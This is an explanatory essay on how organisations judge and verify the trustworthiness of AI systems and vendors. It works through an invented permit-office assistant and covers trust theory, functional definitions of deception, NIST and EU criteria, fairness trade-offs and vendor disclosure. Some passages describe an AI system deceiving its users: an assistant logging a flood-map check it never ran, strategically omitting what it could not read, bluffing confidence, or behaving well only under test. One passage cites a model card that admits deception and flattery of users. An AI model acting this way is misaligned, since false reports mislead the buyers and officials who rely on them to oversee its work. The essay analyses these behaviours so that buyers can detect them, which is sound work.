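# Trustworthiness of AI systems in organisations: definition, verification, and deception by vendors and systems

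## What trust, trustworthiness and deception mean

Organisations buy or build AI systems to sort applications, answer customers, draft reports and write software. Trustworthiness here means the properties of a system or a company that would justify relying on it for a stated use. An organisation can seldom observe those properties directly, so it must decide which claims about them to believe and how to check the others. Most of these claims come from the company selling the system. Management scholars, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have each worked on parts of this problem, and they use the same words in different senses.

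Companies can mislead their customers about what a product does. An AI system that writes in sentences and carries out tasks by itself can also give its users a false impression, for instance by producing a record of a check it never ran. People call both of these deception, but the word developed to describe human beings and needs some care when applied to companies or AI systems.

### A permit office as the example

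An invented example helps to keep the terms apart. A city receives more building-permit applications than its officials can read. It buys an assistant, a program that runs on a large language model (a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own). For each application the assistant reads the form and the plans, then classifies the application either as complete and within the rules or as one that an official must examine. The city is the *buyer*: it uses the system and answers for the results. The company that sells the assistant is the *vendor*. A different company, the *developer*, trained the underlying model. The vendor makes four claims:

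1. The assistant classifies 95% of applications correctly.
2. It runs on a particular, named model.
3. The vendor holds certificates from outside bodies.
4. The assistant reports truthfully what it has done with each application.

Each of the four claims could be true or false regardless of the others. *Verification* means checking a claim against evidence that the vendor does not control.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

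*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...", a definition that much of the later work on AI borrows. The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, and is willing to depend on that whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Predictability is not enough for trust. If a manager punishes everyone who brings bad news, employees can predict his reaction, but they won't make themselves vulnerable by bringing him any. Cooperation is not enough either, because an employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts if a powerful boss would punish the colleague for harming her. By the same reasoning, a city can use an AI assistant with hardly any trust if it withholds payment until the assistant performs and has an official re-read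 every file. These checks remove most of the city's vulnerability, but also most of the savings from using the assistant.

Trust is an attitude of the party that relies, and trustworthiness is a property of the party or thing relied on. Reliance is behaviour, which Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) describe in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* as a decision or action that takes the system's recommendation into account. Singh and Mayer point out in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations* that people also rely for reasons unrelated to trust. The obvious one is a lack of alternatives. An official with four hundred files to process may accept an AI assistant's classifications while thinking poorly of them. Usage figures from a vendor's other customers are therefore weak evidence that those customers trust the system.

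People may rely on a system when it is wrong (overtrust) or ignore it when it is right (disuse). Visser and colleagues point out that the 1995 definition helps only with disuse, which falls as people become more willing to be vulnerable. Avoiding overtrust requires spotting reasons not to rely on the system. They favour treating distrust as a separate dimension from trust, so that a buyer can have a lot of both and pursue the gains while watching for harm. They concede that few researchers have tested the idea.

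### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues name three factors that make a party worth trusting. *Ability* is the set of skills that gives a party influence in a particular domain, so a good analyst may deserve trust with figures but not with an important customer. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the trusting party believes the other wants to do good to it, apart from any profit motive, as when a mentor helps a protégé without having to. *Integrity* is the perception that the other keeps to principles the trusting party finds acceptable. A firm that faithfully follows the single principle of profit at any cost therefore has no integrity in this sense, unless its customer shares the principle.

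Each factor can vary by degrees, independently of the others, and their importance changes over the course of a relationship. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most at the start, because people can learn about it from third parties, while signs of benevolence take time to accumulate. A city that has never dealt with the vendor is at this early stage.

All three factors in the 1995 model are perceptions. Mayer helped devise that model, and Singh and Mayer still define trustworthiness as the trusting party's evaluation of the other party. Asking whether that evaluation is correct requires a separate term for the properties being evaluated. Here, as in most of the recent AI literature, "trustworthiness" refers to those properties.

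Some parts of the scheme fit software better than others. Researchers on automation translated ability, integrity and benevolence into performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why people developed it), and *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) applied this translation to AI. Performance is a property of the software, but purpose is a fact about the people who made it. Singh and Mayer reach a similar result. They object that calling software benevolent hides what people and organisations contributed to its behaviour, since one can talk about any device as if it had a mind, even a thermostat that "intends" to warm the room. They would therefore judge the AI together with the organisation that deploys it, which their model permits because it was meant to apply to groups and organisations as well as individuals.

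Ability applies fully to the permit assistant, since one can ask how well the program classifies applications, and the 95% claim is an answer. Integrity applies partly to the program, whose record of its work somebody can check against the work itself, and partly to the vendor, which has to deliver the model it named and keep its word when that costs money. Benevolence applies only to people, and the city has to ask whom they are benevolent towards. Singh and Mayer give the case of a bank whose system favours married applicants for mortgages. A married couple who dislike such discrimination could reasonably judge the system high in benevolence towards them and low in integrity. The permit assistant could likewise serve the city's interest in speed at the expense of residents whose plans are unusual.

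### Whether software can be trustworthy at all

Some philosophers think the whole phrase "trustworthy AI" is a mistake. Much of their argument goes back to Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which separates trusting people from merely relying on their habits. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular routine as a clock. If Kant had overslept, they would have had cause for annoyance and no cause to feel betrayed, since he had never taken on the job of keeping their time. Trust, for Baier, is reliance on another's good will. (Reliance in this literature is an attitude of counting on something, rather than the observable behaviour that Visser and colleagues have in mind.)

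Mark Ryan applied the distinction between trust and reliance to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020), partly in response to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had made trustworthy AI its goal. Among the main accounts of trust, affective ones require that the trusted party have emotions, and normative ones require that others can hold it responsible. AI meets neither requirement. It satisfies the rational account, which treats trust as an expectation about performance, but Ryan argues that this account describes reliance rather than trust. He also worries that calling machines trustworthy makes them seem like persons and draws responsibility away from those who build and use them.

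Onora O'Neill's work bears indirectly on the dispute. She has long argued that people should aim to place trust well, in those who are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, rather than simply to trust more. Software can be competent and reliable, but honesty belongs more naturally to those who make claims and commitments, which in the case of the permit assistant means the vendor.

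Defenders of the phrase have several replies. Simion and Kelp, in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), argue that a thing's function can give it obligations, so a system can meet or fail to meet them without having feelings. Zanotti and colleagues, in *Keep Trusting!*, treat trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a common core, and argue that the prevailing views overlook the values that go into a system's design. In computer science, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), argue that all trust in AI is trust in an explicit or implicit contract, and that a model is trustworthy *to that contract* if it is capable of keeping it. They chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the AI's developer.

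They concede a good deal to Ryan. They reserve "trust" for automation to which the user attributes intent and call anything else reliance. This would mean that an official who attributes intent to the assistant trusts it, while a colleague who doesn't only relies on it. Ryan's worry about responsibility seems the part of the dispute that matters most to a buyer, and it applies whichever word is used. Even when the software's properties justify relying on it, only the vendor can have obligations to the city.

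### Cues and warranted trust

Suppose the assistant does have such properties, or lacks them. The city still has to find out. Schlicker and Langer (2021), in *Towards Warranted Trust*, model that step with an idea from the psychology of how people judge each other's character. Nobody can observe a system's actual trustworthiness, so people infer it from cues and arrive at a perceived trustworthiness, which may or may not match. In a fuller version, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, explain what a good match depends on:

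- *Relevance*: results on the task itself say much about a system, and the popularity of the brand says little.
- *Availability*: the quality of the training data would be a relevant cue, but users often have no access to it.
- *Detection*: a user may miss a document that sits behind a faint link.
- *Utilisation*: users may weigh a cue badly even when they have seen it. Lay people seem to give a handful of personal experiences more weight than large-scale tests.

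Some cues influence people even though they have no connection with quality. For example, a designer can give any system a human-like manner, regardless of what it can do.

In Schlicker and colleagues' model, actual trustworthiness also depends on the standards of the person relying on the system. A diagnostic system with 85% accuracy may be trustworthy for a novice, who would do worse alone, and untrustworthy for an expert, who needs 95% before it adds anything. The system may perform differently for different people too. For example, it might recognise 95% of melanomas on light skin but 80% on dark skin (the figures are illustrative). Judgements of trustworthiness also spread from one party to another. A certifier's verdict becomes a cue for a buyer, whose decision becomes a cue for the next buyer, so an early mistake can look to later buyers like growing agreement.

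Trust can also match trustworthiness by luck. Jacovi and colleagues exclude such cases by calling trust *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Formally, a person's trust in a model to keep some contract is warranted if changing the model's ability to keep that contract would change the trust. Their example is a product with an attractive interface and a good model, both the result of a large budget. A user who trusts the product because of its interface is right about it, but the trust is unwarranted because the user would have trusted a worse model with the same interface just as much.

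This yields a test: measure trust, alter the system's real quality (handicap it, or swap in one that is always right), and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. The city could run the test on old files with known outcomes. If officials feel equally confident in a handicapped version of the assistant, their confidence isn't based on its performance. Jacovi and colleagues cite experiments in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust, though they call this research underdeveloped.

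Their analysis also applies to the 95% claim. A model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time is no better than a coin. If an explanation shows users which half it gets right, they can rely on it for those questions, although its average accuracy is unchanged. On this analysis, trust in a system's correctness amounts to knowing the pattern that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A city that knew the assistant's errors fell mostly on listed buildings could send those files to an official, which it could not do if it knew only the 95% figure.

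Their definition counts a model as trustworthy if it is *capable* of keeping the contract, which is weak for present purposes. A capable model could still fail to keep the contract in use, for instance by behaving well only under test. They soften this by tying every contract to a context, but a buyer still needs to know what the system will do in ordinary use as well as what it can do.

Cues allow deception because anyone who can produce a cue without the quality it signals can raise a system's perceived trustworthiness without raising its actual trustworthiness. Liao and Sundar therefore recommend "expensive" cues, which take enough resources to produce that dishonest makers cannot easily copy them.

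### Deception by intent and by function

Philosophers have usually defined deception as a deliberate attempt to make someone believe something false. This definition works for people, because others can often establish a person's intentions from what they knew and wrote, but it is harder to apply to AI. Some researchers use a model's written reasoning as a proxy for its intentions, though researchers disagree about how accurately that text reflects the model's internal processes.

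The other definition looks at what a signal does. It comes from biology, where a harmless hoverfly escapes birds because it carries the yellow and black bands of a wasp. The fly intends nothing. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, adapt this idea to software. A signaller emits a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold together:

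- the receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain;
- the action is a rational response to what the receiver believes;
- that belief is at odds with the signaller's own belief.

The last condition compares the receiver's belief with the signaller's, not with the facts. Four versions of the vendor's accuracy claim show where the definitions differ. In all four, the city believes the assistant gets 95% of its applications right, and buys it.

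| What happened | Deception by intent? | Deception by function? |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the vendor's test produced the 95%. The vendor believes it; the true rate is 88%. | No | No, the vendor shares the city's belief |
| The vendor measured 88% and wrote 95%. | Yes | Yes |
| The vendor measured 95% on garden sheds and fences only, and left that out. | Only if it meant the city to misread the figure | Yes |
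| The vendor measured 88% and wrote 95%. The city's files are easier, and the rate there really is 95%. | Attempted only | Yes, although the belief is true |

The last row is unusual, and Chen and colleagues do not use it consistently, since elsewhere they describe deception as inducing false beliefs. The false belief is what harms a buyer, so deception by companies and software alike can be defined as causing false beliefs in others in a way that serves the deceiver's goal, or the goal developers trained a system to pursue, with or without conscious intent.

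The third condition also poses a difficulty, because it requires the signaller to have a belief, although Chen and colleagues want to avoid assumptions about mental states. It is hard to establish what a language model "believes", and not much easier to establish what a company believes when its engineers know one figure and its sales staff have only ever seen another.

### Error, exaggeration and omission

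A false statement can benefit the system that makes it without being deceptive. Suppose the permit assistant's record for an application lists a check against the flood map, although the map was offline that day. Chen and colleagues would call this an error if it arose because the model lacked information, even if the complete-looking record pleased an official. They would call it deception if the falsehood worked like a strategy, which has three observable signs: the false signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the system grows, it recurs in similar situations, and it demonstrably changes what the receiver believes and does. Establishing these signs takes many observations, and preferably experiments, so a city that finds one false entry has grounds for checking several hundred more records.

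The same criteria apply to companies. A vendor's engineers might look for bugs whenever a test result is low but never when it is high. Nobody lies, and everyone believes the published figure, but the remaining errors tend to inflate it because high results benefit the vendor. This is carelessness if judged by intent, but by function it is close to deception, and it may well be more common than outright lying.

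Indifference to the truth, which philosophers following Harry Frankfurt call bullshit, lies between error and deception. Some writers apply the term to language models in general. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from deception by whether the gains are incidental or reliably produced, which only repeated observation can show.

Exaggeration is a matter of degree. A vendor that calls its product "outstanding" gives the city nothing that could turn out false. "95%" can turn out false, and so can an expression of certainty from the assistant about a file on which it is often wrong. Chen and colleagues class deliberate overstatement of knowledge or confidence as bluffing, a form of deception. (The law draws its own line for companies.)

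Omission is harder to catch because it involves no false sentence. A definition that counts only false statements would exclude it, but the functional definition includes what Chen and colleagues call strategic silence. Silence misleads when the receiver has reason to infer something from it. If the assistant normally notes any page it could not read, a record without such a note implies that it read every page.

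## How organisations turn trustworthiness into criteria

Organisations cannot test trustworthiness directly. Governments and expert groups have split it into lists of qualities, and each organisation then has to turn the qualities it cares about into criteria that a system can fail. For example, an official can test whether an AI permit assistant clears applications that break the fire code.

### The two main lists

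The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. The European Commission's expert group on AI published seven requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019. In 2020 it added the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a set of checklists that organisations use to assess their own systems. The table compares the two lists. The matches are approximate, and the last column gives only one possible interpretation of each item.

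| NIST characteristic | Nearest EU requirement | A question for the permit office |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety | Does the assistant classify this city's applications correctly? |
| Safe | Technical robustness and safety | Could a dangerous building get a permit unread? |
| Secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety | Could an applicant hide text in a plan that changes the result? |
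| Accountable and transparent | Transparency; accountability | Does the record show what the assistant checked, and who answers for it? |
| Explainable and interpretable | Transparency | Can an official see which rule led to a classification? |
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance | Who else receives residents' floor plans? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Does the assistant make more mistakes in some districts? |
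| No close counterpart | Human agency and oversight | Can officials overrule it, and do they? |
| No close counterpart | Societal and environmental well-being | What does it do to housing and to energy use? |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness. This makes sense for a buyer, because an assistant that misclassifies half its files is of little use even if it is private, secure and well explained.

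Both lists are voluntary. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. Other documents continue to build on the framework. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes a December 2025 draft on the security risks of AI, which draws on this framework but takes its structure from NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework. In February 2026 a partnership led by the US Treasury published an expanded version of the NIST AI framework for banks and insurers. In Europe, the AI Act became law in August 2024 and turns many of the expert group's concerns into legal duties, which take effect in stages. Researchers still use the group's 2019 requirements. In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) organised interviews with fifteen industry professionals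 around them, partly because companies already knew them.

AI ethics guidelines mostly agree on what belongs on such a list. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten earlier reviews of these guidelines, the largest of which covered 200 documents. The most common principles closely matched the seven EU requirements, though the reviews also included professional responsibility, which the EU list lacks. This agreement is probably weaker evidence than it looks, since the ten reviews must have counted many of the same documents. Agreeing to such principles also commits a vendor to little, since it can endorse fairness and accountability without changing its product.

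### From an item to a criterion

To turn an item on a list into a criterion, an organisation needs to add a stated use, a measure, a threshold, the evidence the buyer will accept, a responsible person and an expiry date. The examples below show these elements for two of the NIST characteristics, with invented figures.

| | Valid and reliable | Accountable and transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Sorting applications for extensions, garages, sheds and fences; officials read everything else | The same |
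| Measure | Share of defective applications that the assistant clears; share of sound ones that it sends to an official needlessly | Share of the checks in the assistant's record that really took place |
| Threshold | At most 2%; at most 10% | 100% in the files sampled |
| Evidence accepted | Past files that the city picks and two officials judge without seeing the assistant's answer | Access logs of the city's own flood map and land register |
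| Responsible person | Head of the permit office | Head of internal audit |
| Expiry | After a year, or when the model or the building code changes | After a year, or when the model changes |

The stated use comes first because the other criteria depend on it. Accuracy on sheds and fences is weak evidence of accuracy on extensions. If the city never wrote down what the assistant was for, it can't object when the vendor tests the assistant on something easier.

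Choosing the measure takes the most thought, and the vendor's 95% is a poor one. Suppose the city receives 10,000 applications a year, of which 1,000 are defective. An assistant that is right 95% of the time makes 500 mistakes, and all of them could be defective applications that it clears, half of the total. A program that cleared everything without reading it would be right 90% of the time. An assistant exactly at the two limits in the table would clear only 20 defective applications but send 900 sound ones to officials unnecessarily, so it would be right 90.8% of the time. The city should still prefer it if clearing a plan with a missing fire exit is much worse than wasting half an hour of an official's time.

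The thresholds set how often the city will accept each kind of mistake. The officials' own error rate is a sensible starting point. The city should write the thresholds down before it sees any results, because an error rate of 3% looks much more acceptable once the contract is nearly signed.

Many organisations give up on getting evidence. Of the fifteen people McCormack and colleagues interviewed, eleven complained of too much reliance on good faith and assumptions, ten said they had to take outside suppliers' compliance on blind faith, and eight mentioned a lack of tools for assessing AI. The interviewees all worked in Ireland or the UK and came from the researchers' own networks, so these counts are weak evidence about companies in general, but the complaint is easy to believe. The city in the table avoids relying on the vendor's word by accepting only evidence that the vendor does not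 produce, such as the flood-map logs, which are kept on the city's own server.

Ten of the fifteen also wanted clearer lines of responsibility. The person named in a criterion needs the power to switch the system off, and ideally an incentive to do so. The expiry date matters because an approval applies to a particular model, set of rules and mix of applications, all of which change. For this or similar reasons, three interviewees thought ISO standards were no longer sufficient and wanted real-time technical checks. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, offers only high-level guidance.

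Some aspects of trustworthiness, such as societal well-being in a permit office, are hard to express as a measure and a threshold. Organisations usually substitute a criterion about procedure, for instance that any resident can have an official review a decision within ten days. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes an extensive example, a 2026 version for banks and insurers that expands NIST's framework into 230 controls, with examples of "effective evidence" for each. Under the controls that Mondaq summarises, an organisation sets up a process for choosing outside AI products, writes a policy on acceptable use, examines privacy risks and documents the result. These steps are worth taking, but a bank could take them all and still run a system that gets a third of its cases wrong, because these controls test how the bank behaves and not how well the software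 works. A buyer needs both kinds of criteria and should know which are which.

Criteria are just as necessary for systems built in-house. If the city's IT department builds the assistant, probably on an outside developer's model, the project team takes the vendor's place. It quotes an accuracy figure, has usually picked the test files, and wants approval because next year's budget depends on it. The advantage of building in-house is that the city can inspect logs, settings and test data that a vendor might keep secret. But the city can't withhold payment from itself, and the people best able to judge the system are often those who built it. Thirteen of the fifteen interviewees spoke of a rush to introduce AI without proper thought about risk. Whoever signs off should therefore work outside the project team, and the team should not choose the files for the final test.

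### How researchers define and measure trustworthiness

A city might hope to find ready-made measures in the research literature. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed how two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, had treated trustworthiness since 2018 in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*. They screened 235 papers that used the word "trustworthiness" and kept 43 that engaged with it closely enough.

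The definitions fell into seven themes. Some papers base trustworthiness on transparency, some on benchmarks and audits, and some on a technically sound system that justifies reliance. Others focus on people's habit of seeing AI as human, on ethical questions such as fairness, or on regulation and harm to society. The seventh theme is borrowed definitions, including the 1995 model of ability, benevolence and integrity. When the reviewers counted the qualities named in an ISO standard on trustworthiness, transparency appeared in 21 of the 43 papers, accountability in 12, and reliability and safety in 3 each. This is strange given that validity and reliability form the base of NIST's list. The choice of conferences must partly explain it, because engineers who study reliability publish elsewhere and often don't call it trustworthiness.

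Mehrotra and colleagues found that the field confuses measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. Some papers use questionnaires or count how often people accept an AI's answers, but neither method shows whether the system is any good. Others use error rates, interviews, ethical charters or standard documentation, and the reviewers found no agreement on what counts as a valid measurement.

They also checked whether each paper had confirmed its measures, either with objective evidence ("verification" in the ISO standards) or in real use ("validation"). They found no explicit attempt at either in 34 of the 43 papers. The other nine all worked in controlled settings, and five of them used surveys, so most of this checking also involved asking people. The permit office will have to build most of its own measures.

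### One score or a profile

Once an organisation has a dozen criteria, somebody will want to add them up. A profile keeps them apart. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, who come mainly from Sandia and Los Alamos, two US national laboratories, propose one in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025). An expert first fixes the user and the task, then gives the system a level from 1 (not addressed) to 4 (comprehensive) on five dimensions:

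- how well its performance is known;
- how thoroughly anyone has measured its bias and its robustness;
- transparency;
- safety and security;
- usability.

A system reaches a level only by meeting all of that level's requirements, so strength in one respect can't make up for a gap in another.

One of their examples is ChatGPT, running GPT-4, answering nuclear science questions for an analyst who checks compliance with non-proliferation agreements. It got level 3 for usability, level 1 for transparency because outsiders cannot examine the model's internal parameters, and level 2 for everything else. Its performance level was low because nobody had tested it systematically on nuclear questions. General science benchmarks existed, but the only public set of nuclear questions they knew of had 100 items. Their other example is PhaseNet, a program that finds the arrival of earthquake waves in sensor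 data. For analysing Italian earthquakes, it got level 3 for performance, level 2 for transparency and level 1 for the rest. Researchers had tested it on Italian data and found that it detects about 80% of the arrivals, give or take 5 percentage points.

Averaging the levels gives ChatGPT a score of 2.0 and PhaseNet 1.6, although PhaseNet's users know far better how often it is right. Nobody would choose between the two systems, because they do different jobs, but the comparison shows that an overall score can hide such a difference.

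A high level in the performance dimension means that people know the system's performance well, not that the performance is good. If the city carefully tested the assistant on its own files and found it right 60% of the time, with a margin of error, the assistant could earn level 3. A vendor could then truthfully put "level 3 for performance" in a brochure and still mislead buyers. Steinmetz and colleagues intend readers to see the levels alongside the performance figures, and a buyer's decision depends on those figures and the thresholds.

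Papademas and colleagues try to make assessment less subjective. Organisations that fill in ALTAI grade themselves, and the proposal replaces some of that judgement with PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search results. PageRank rates a web page highly if highly rated pages link to it. TrustRank, a later variant, starts from a few pages that people have judged trustworthy and passes their trust along the links. In the proposal, parts of an AI system and the requirements they serve take the place of web pages, dependencies take the place of links, and the calculation gives each part a score.

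The scores are less objective than they look. In a hypothetical system with four aspects of technical robustness and thirteen components, accuracy scores 0.18 if the assessor initially marks accuracy and reliability as trusted, but 0 if the assessor marks reliability and the fallback plan instead. The calculation uses no measurement of accuracy. The algorithm also divides each score by the total, so the scores always add up to 1. A system with excellent parts and one with poor parts would get identical scores if their diagrams and starting choices were the same, so a buyer cannot set a threshold for the scores.

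The method may have a more modest use in finding components that much depends on but nobody has vouched for. These score high on PageRank and low on TrustRank. In the permit assistant, one might be the software that turns drawings into text, since every later check relies on it. Papademas and colleagues recommend monitoring such components, but concede that they lacked data on real systems and that the pattern of connections cannot capture everything that matters.

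### Why the criteria conflict

Criteria from the same list can conflict. To compare error rates between groups of residents, the city needs to know who belongs to which group, and a privacy criterion may stop it from collecting that information. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a tension between researchers who want to understand how a system works and those who would accept a system nobody understands if it is proven reliable. An organisation can usually find some compromise in such cases, but fairness criteria can be mathematically impossible to satisfy together.

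Suppose the city compares two districts. In a new estate of standard houses, 900 of 1,000 applications are sound. In the old quarter, with its odd plots and listed buildings, 600 of 1,000 are. These shares are the *base rates*. Three common fairness criteria then apply:

- *Statistical parity*: the assistant clears the same share of applications in both districts.
- *Equalised odds*: it clears the same share of the sound applications in both districts, and the same share of the defective ones.
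- *Calibration*: its output means the same in both districts. If it gives an application an 80% chance of being sound, 80% of such applications are sound in each. For a plain yes or no, the counterpart is that cleared applications turn out sound equally often.

Let the assistant satisfy equalised odds by clearing 90% of sound and 10% of defective applications everywhere.

| | New estate | Old quarter |
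|---|---|---|
| Sound applications cleared | 810 of 900 | 540 of 600 |
| Defective applications cleared | 10 of 100 | 40 of 400 |
| Share of all applications cleared | 82% | 58% |
| Share of cleared applications that are sound | 98.8% | 93.1% |

Both other criteria fail, and better software could not satisfy all three. If *b* is a district's base rate (the share of its applications that are sound), *t* the share of sound applications cleared and *f* the share of defective ones cleared, then the share of all applications cleared is *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*. When *t* and *f* are the same in both districts, as equalised odds requires, but *b* differs, the totals can match, as parity requires, only if *t* equals *f*. The assistant then clears defective applications as readily as sound ones, so 90% of the cleared files are sound in one district and 60% in the other, and calibration fails. A perfect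 assistant would satisfy equalised odds and calibration, but it would violate parity by clearing 90% of applications in one district and 60% in the other.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a general result of this kind in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova found a similar one in 2017. These results don't settle which criterion to give up, because that depends on who each mistake harms and where the base rates come from. If past officials were stricter with the old quarter than the rules required, the city's records understate its share of sound applications, and an assistant calibrated to those records will also be too strict with the old quarter.

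### When the dashboard improves and the errors move

A buyer who finds that a vendor's model gives unequal results usually can't retrain it and can only adjust its outputs. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works on records from a public college in Ontario. Colleges buy early warning systems that predict which students will not complete their programme, so that advisers can contact them in time. The researchers could not experiment on the college's operational system, so they built a replica from 168,550 student records, treated it as a sealed product, and applied six published methods for making outputs fairer. The results come from 42,138 records held back for testing.

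One method produced the clearest improvement in measured fairness. Before the adjustment, the system predicted success for 96.6% of the women who did succeed and 93.1% of the men, a gap of 3.5 points. Afterwards the figures were 99.8% and 99.5%, a gap of 0.3 points. The method did this by changing 4,842 predictions, nearly all of them to "will succeed". As a result, the share of unsuccessful students whom the system missed, and who therefore never appear on an adviser's list, rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men.

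Another method, designed for statistical parity, predicted success for between 44% and 50% of every sizeable group, but did so by flagging about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 flagged students in the first weeks of term and could no longer use the list to decide where to start.

Two methods widened the gap between domestic and international students in how often the system predicted success. As the researchers had implemented them, both methods assumed that the smallest group was the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for them more often (92% against 76%). One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of unsuccessful international students whom the system missed rose from 56% to 77%. When the researchers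 told both methods to favour the group with the lower rate instead, this method changed no predictions. The other narrowed the gap from 16.1 points to 8.6, but the system then missed more domestic students who needed help.

The remaining two methods had little effect. One changed 23 predictions when set to correct for age, and none when set to correct for gender or residency.

McConvey and colleagues use "fairness theatre" only for adjustments that improve the figures on an institution's dashboard without reducing the errors that affect students, so the term fits only some of the six methods. They write that it "isn't intentional deception". It probably isn't deception under the functional definition either, as long as the college believes its own dashboard. It would become deception if staff learned that the errors had only moved and kept showing the chart to the public, since the college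 gains from looking accountable.

The study covers one college, and the researchers cannot tell how closely their replica resembles the vendor's model, so the exact percentages should not be applied to other systems. The assumption about small groups was part of their own versions of the two methods. Their definition of failure, taken from the college, groups students who failed with those who ran out of money or moved to another institution. However, the arithmetic behind the shifted errors applies generally.

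This is a reason for the permit office to avoid any fairness criterion based on a single number. If the contract only requires equal clearance rates in the two districts, the vendor can comply by clearing more defective applications in the old quarter. The city does better to limit both kinds of mistake in each district and the number of files officials have to read, and to ask how many classifications any adjustment changed and in whose favour. McConvey and colleagues would put such thresholds into the contract, along with regular audits, remedies when the gaps exceed the agreed limits, and a right to retrain the model. They add that a single public institution seldom has the bargaining power to get these terms.

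## What vendors disclose and what buyers can learn from it

Before signing a contract, a city usually has no access logs to inspect and has not yet tested the assistant on its own files, so it must rely on what each vendor chooses to write about its product. Economists studied this situation long before cities bought AI. One of their arguments implies that buyers' ignorance will ruin the market, and another implies that sellers will voluntarily reveal what they know.

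### The market for lemons

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses the used-car market as its main example ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). The owner knows whether a car is good and the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, which reflects the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and when they withdraw, the average gets worse and the price falls further.

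This example applies the arithmetic to permit assistants, using invented figures. Suppose their value to the city is spread evenly between $0 and $300,000 a year, and supplying one costs the vendor two thirds of that value, because better assistants run on more expensive models. Both sides could gain from every sale, but the city can't tell which assistants are better. If it offers $200,000, every vendor will sell, and the average assistant is worth only $150,000. If it offers $150,000, the vendors with the best assistants drop out, the remaining assistants are worth at most $225,000, and the average falls to $112,500. At any price *p* up to $200,000, the assistants on offer are worth between 0 and 1.5*p*, so the average is 0.75*p*. The city would lose money on average at every price, so it buys nothing.

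This depends on the costs, because if supplying an assistant cost less than half its value, the average value of the assistants on offer would be above the price and the city could buy. Software often meets that condition, since a vendor can supply an existing program to another customer cheaply. The damage then probably happens earlier, when a vendor decides how much to spend on quality, expecting that no customer will see the difference. Akerlof added that dishonest sellers harm honest ones as well as their customers, because they drive legitimate business out of the market. He saw guarantees, brand names and licences as ways to limit the problem.

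### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers who can prove their quality will do so. Suppose a city is choosing among five vendors that have measured their accuracy on similar files at 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%. If nobody publishes, the city assumes each vendor has the average accuracy, 85%, so the two best vendors gain by publishing. The average of the other three is 80%, so the vendor with 85% publishes too. The average of the last two is 77.5%, so the vendor with 80% also publishes. The city now knows that the silent vendor is the worst. Vague claims should not help vendors either, because a vendor that had measured 94% would have no reason to write "over 80%".

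If this argument held in practice, governments would not need to require disclosure. It rests on several conditions:

- Buyers can check claims, or somebody punishes false ones. Otherwise the vendor with 75% also writes 95%. (Regulators do act against some false claims about AI.)
- Buyers notice what is missing and think worse of the seller for it.
- Disclosure costs the seller little.
- Buyers can assume that the seller has the information.

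Later economists developed the last two conditions. If good vendors have innocent reasons to stay silent, the city can't conclude much from silence.

### Model cards and fact sheets

The AI industry has standard documents for disclosure. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards*, short documents that accompany a model and describe its intended uses and test results. The same year, IBM researchers proposed *fact sheets* for AI services, modelled on suppliers' declarations that a product conforms to a standard. *System cards* cover the larger product around a model, and *data cards* cover the data behind it.

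Vendors and developers decide how much detail goes into these documents. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card. In the model card it published later, xAI acknowledged deception, flattery of users and political bias, but gave no meaningful detail on what it had done about them. The updated card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". Even a thorough model card would answer few of the city's questions, because it describes the developer's model and not how a vendor's assistant reads floor plans.

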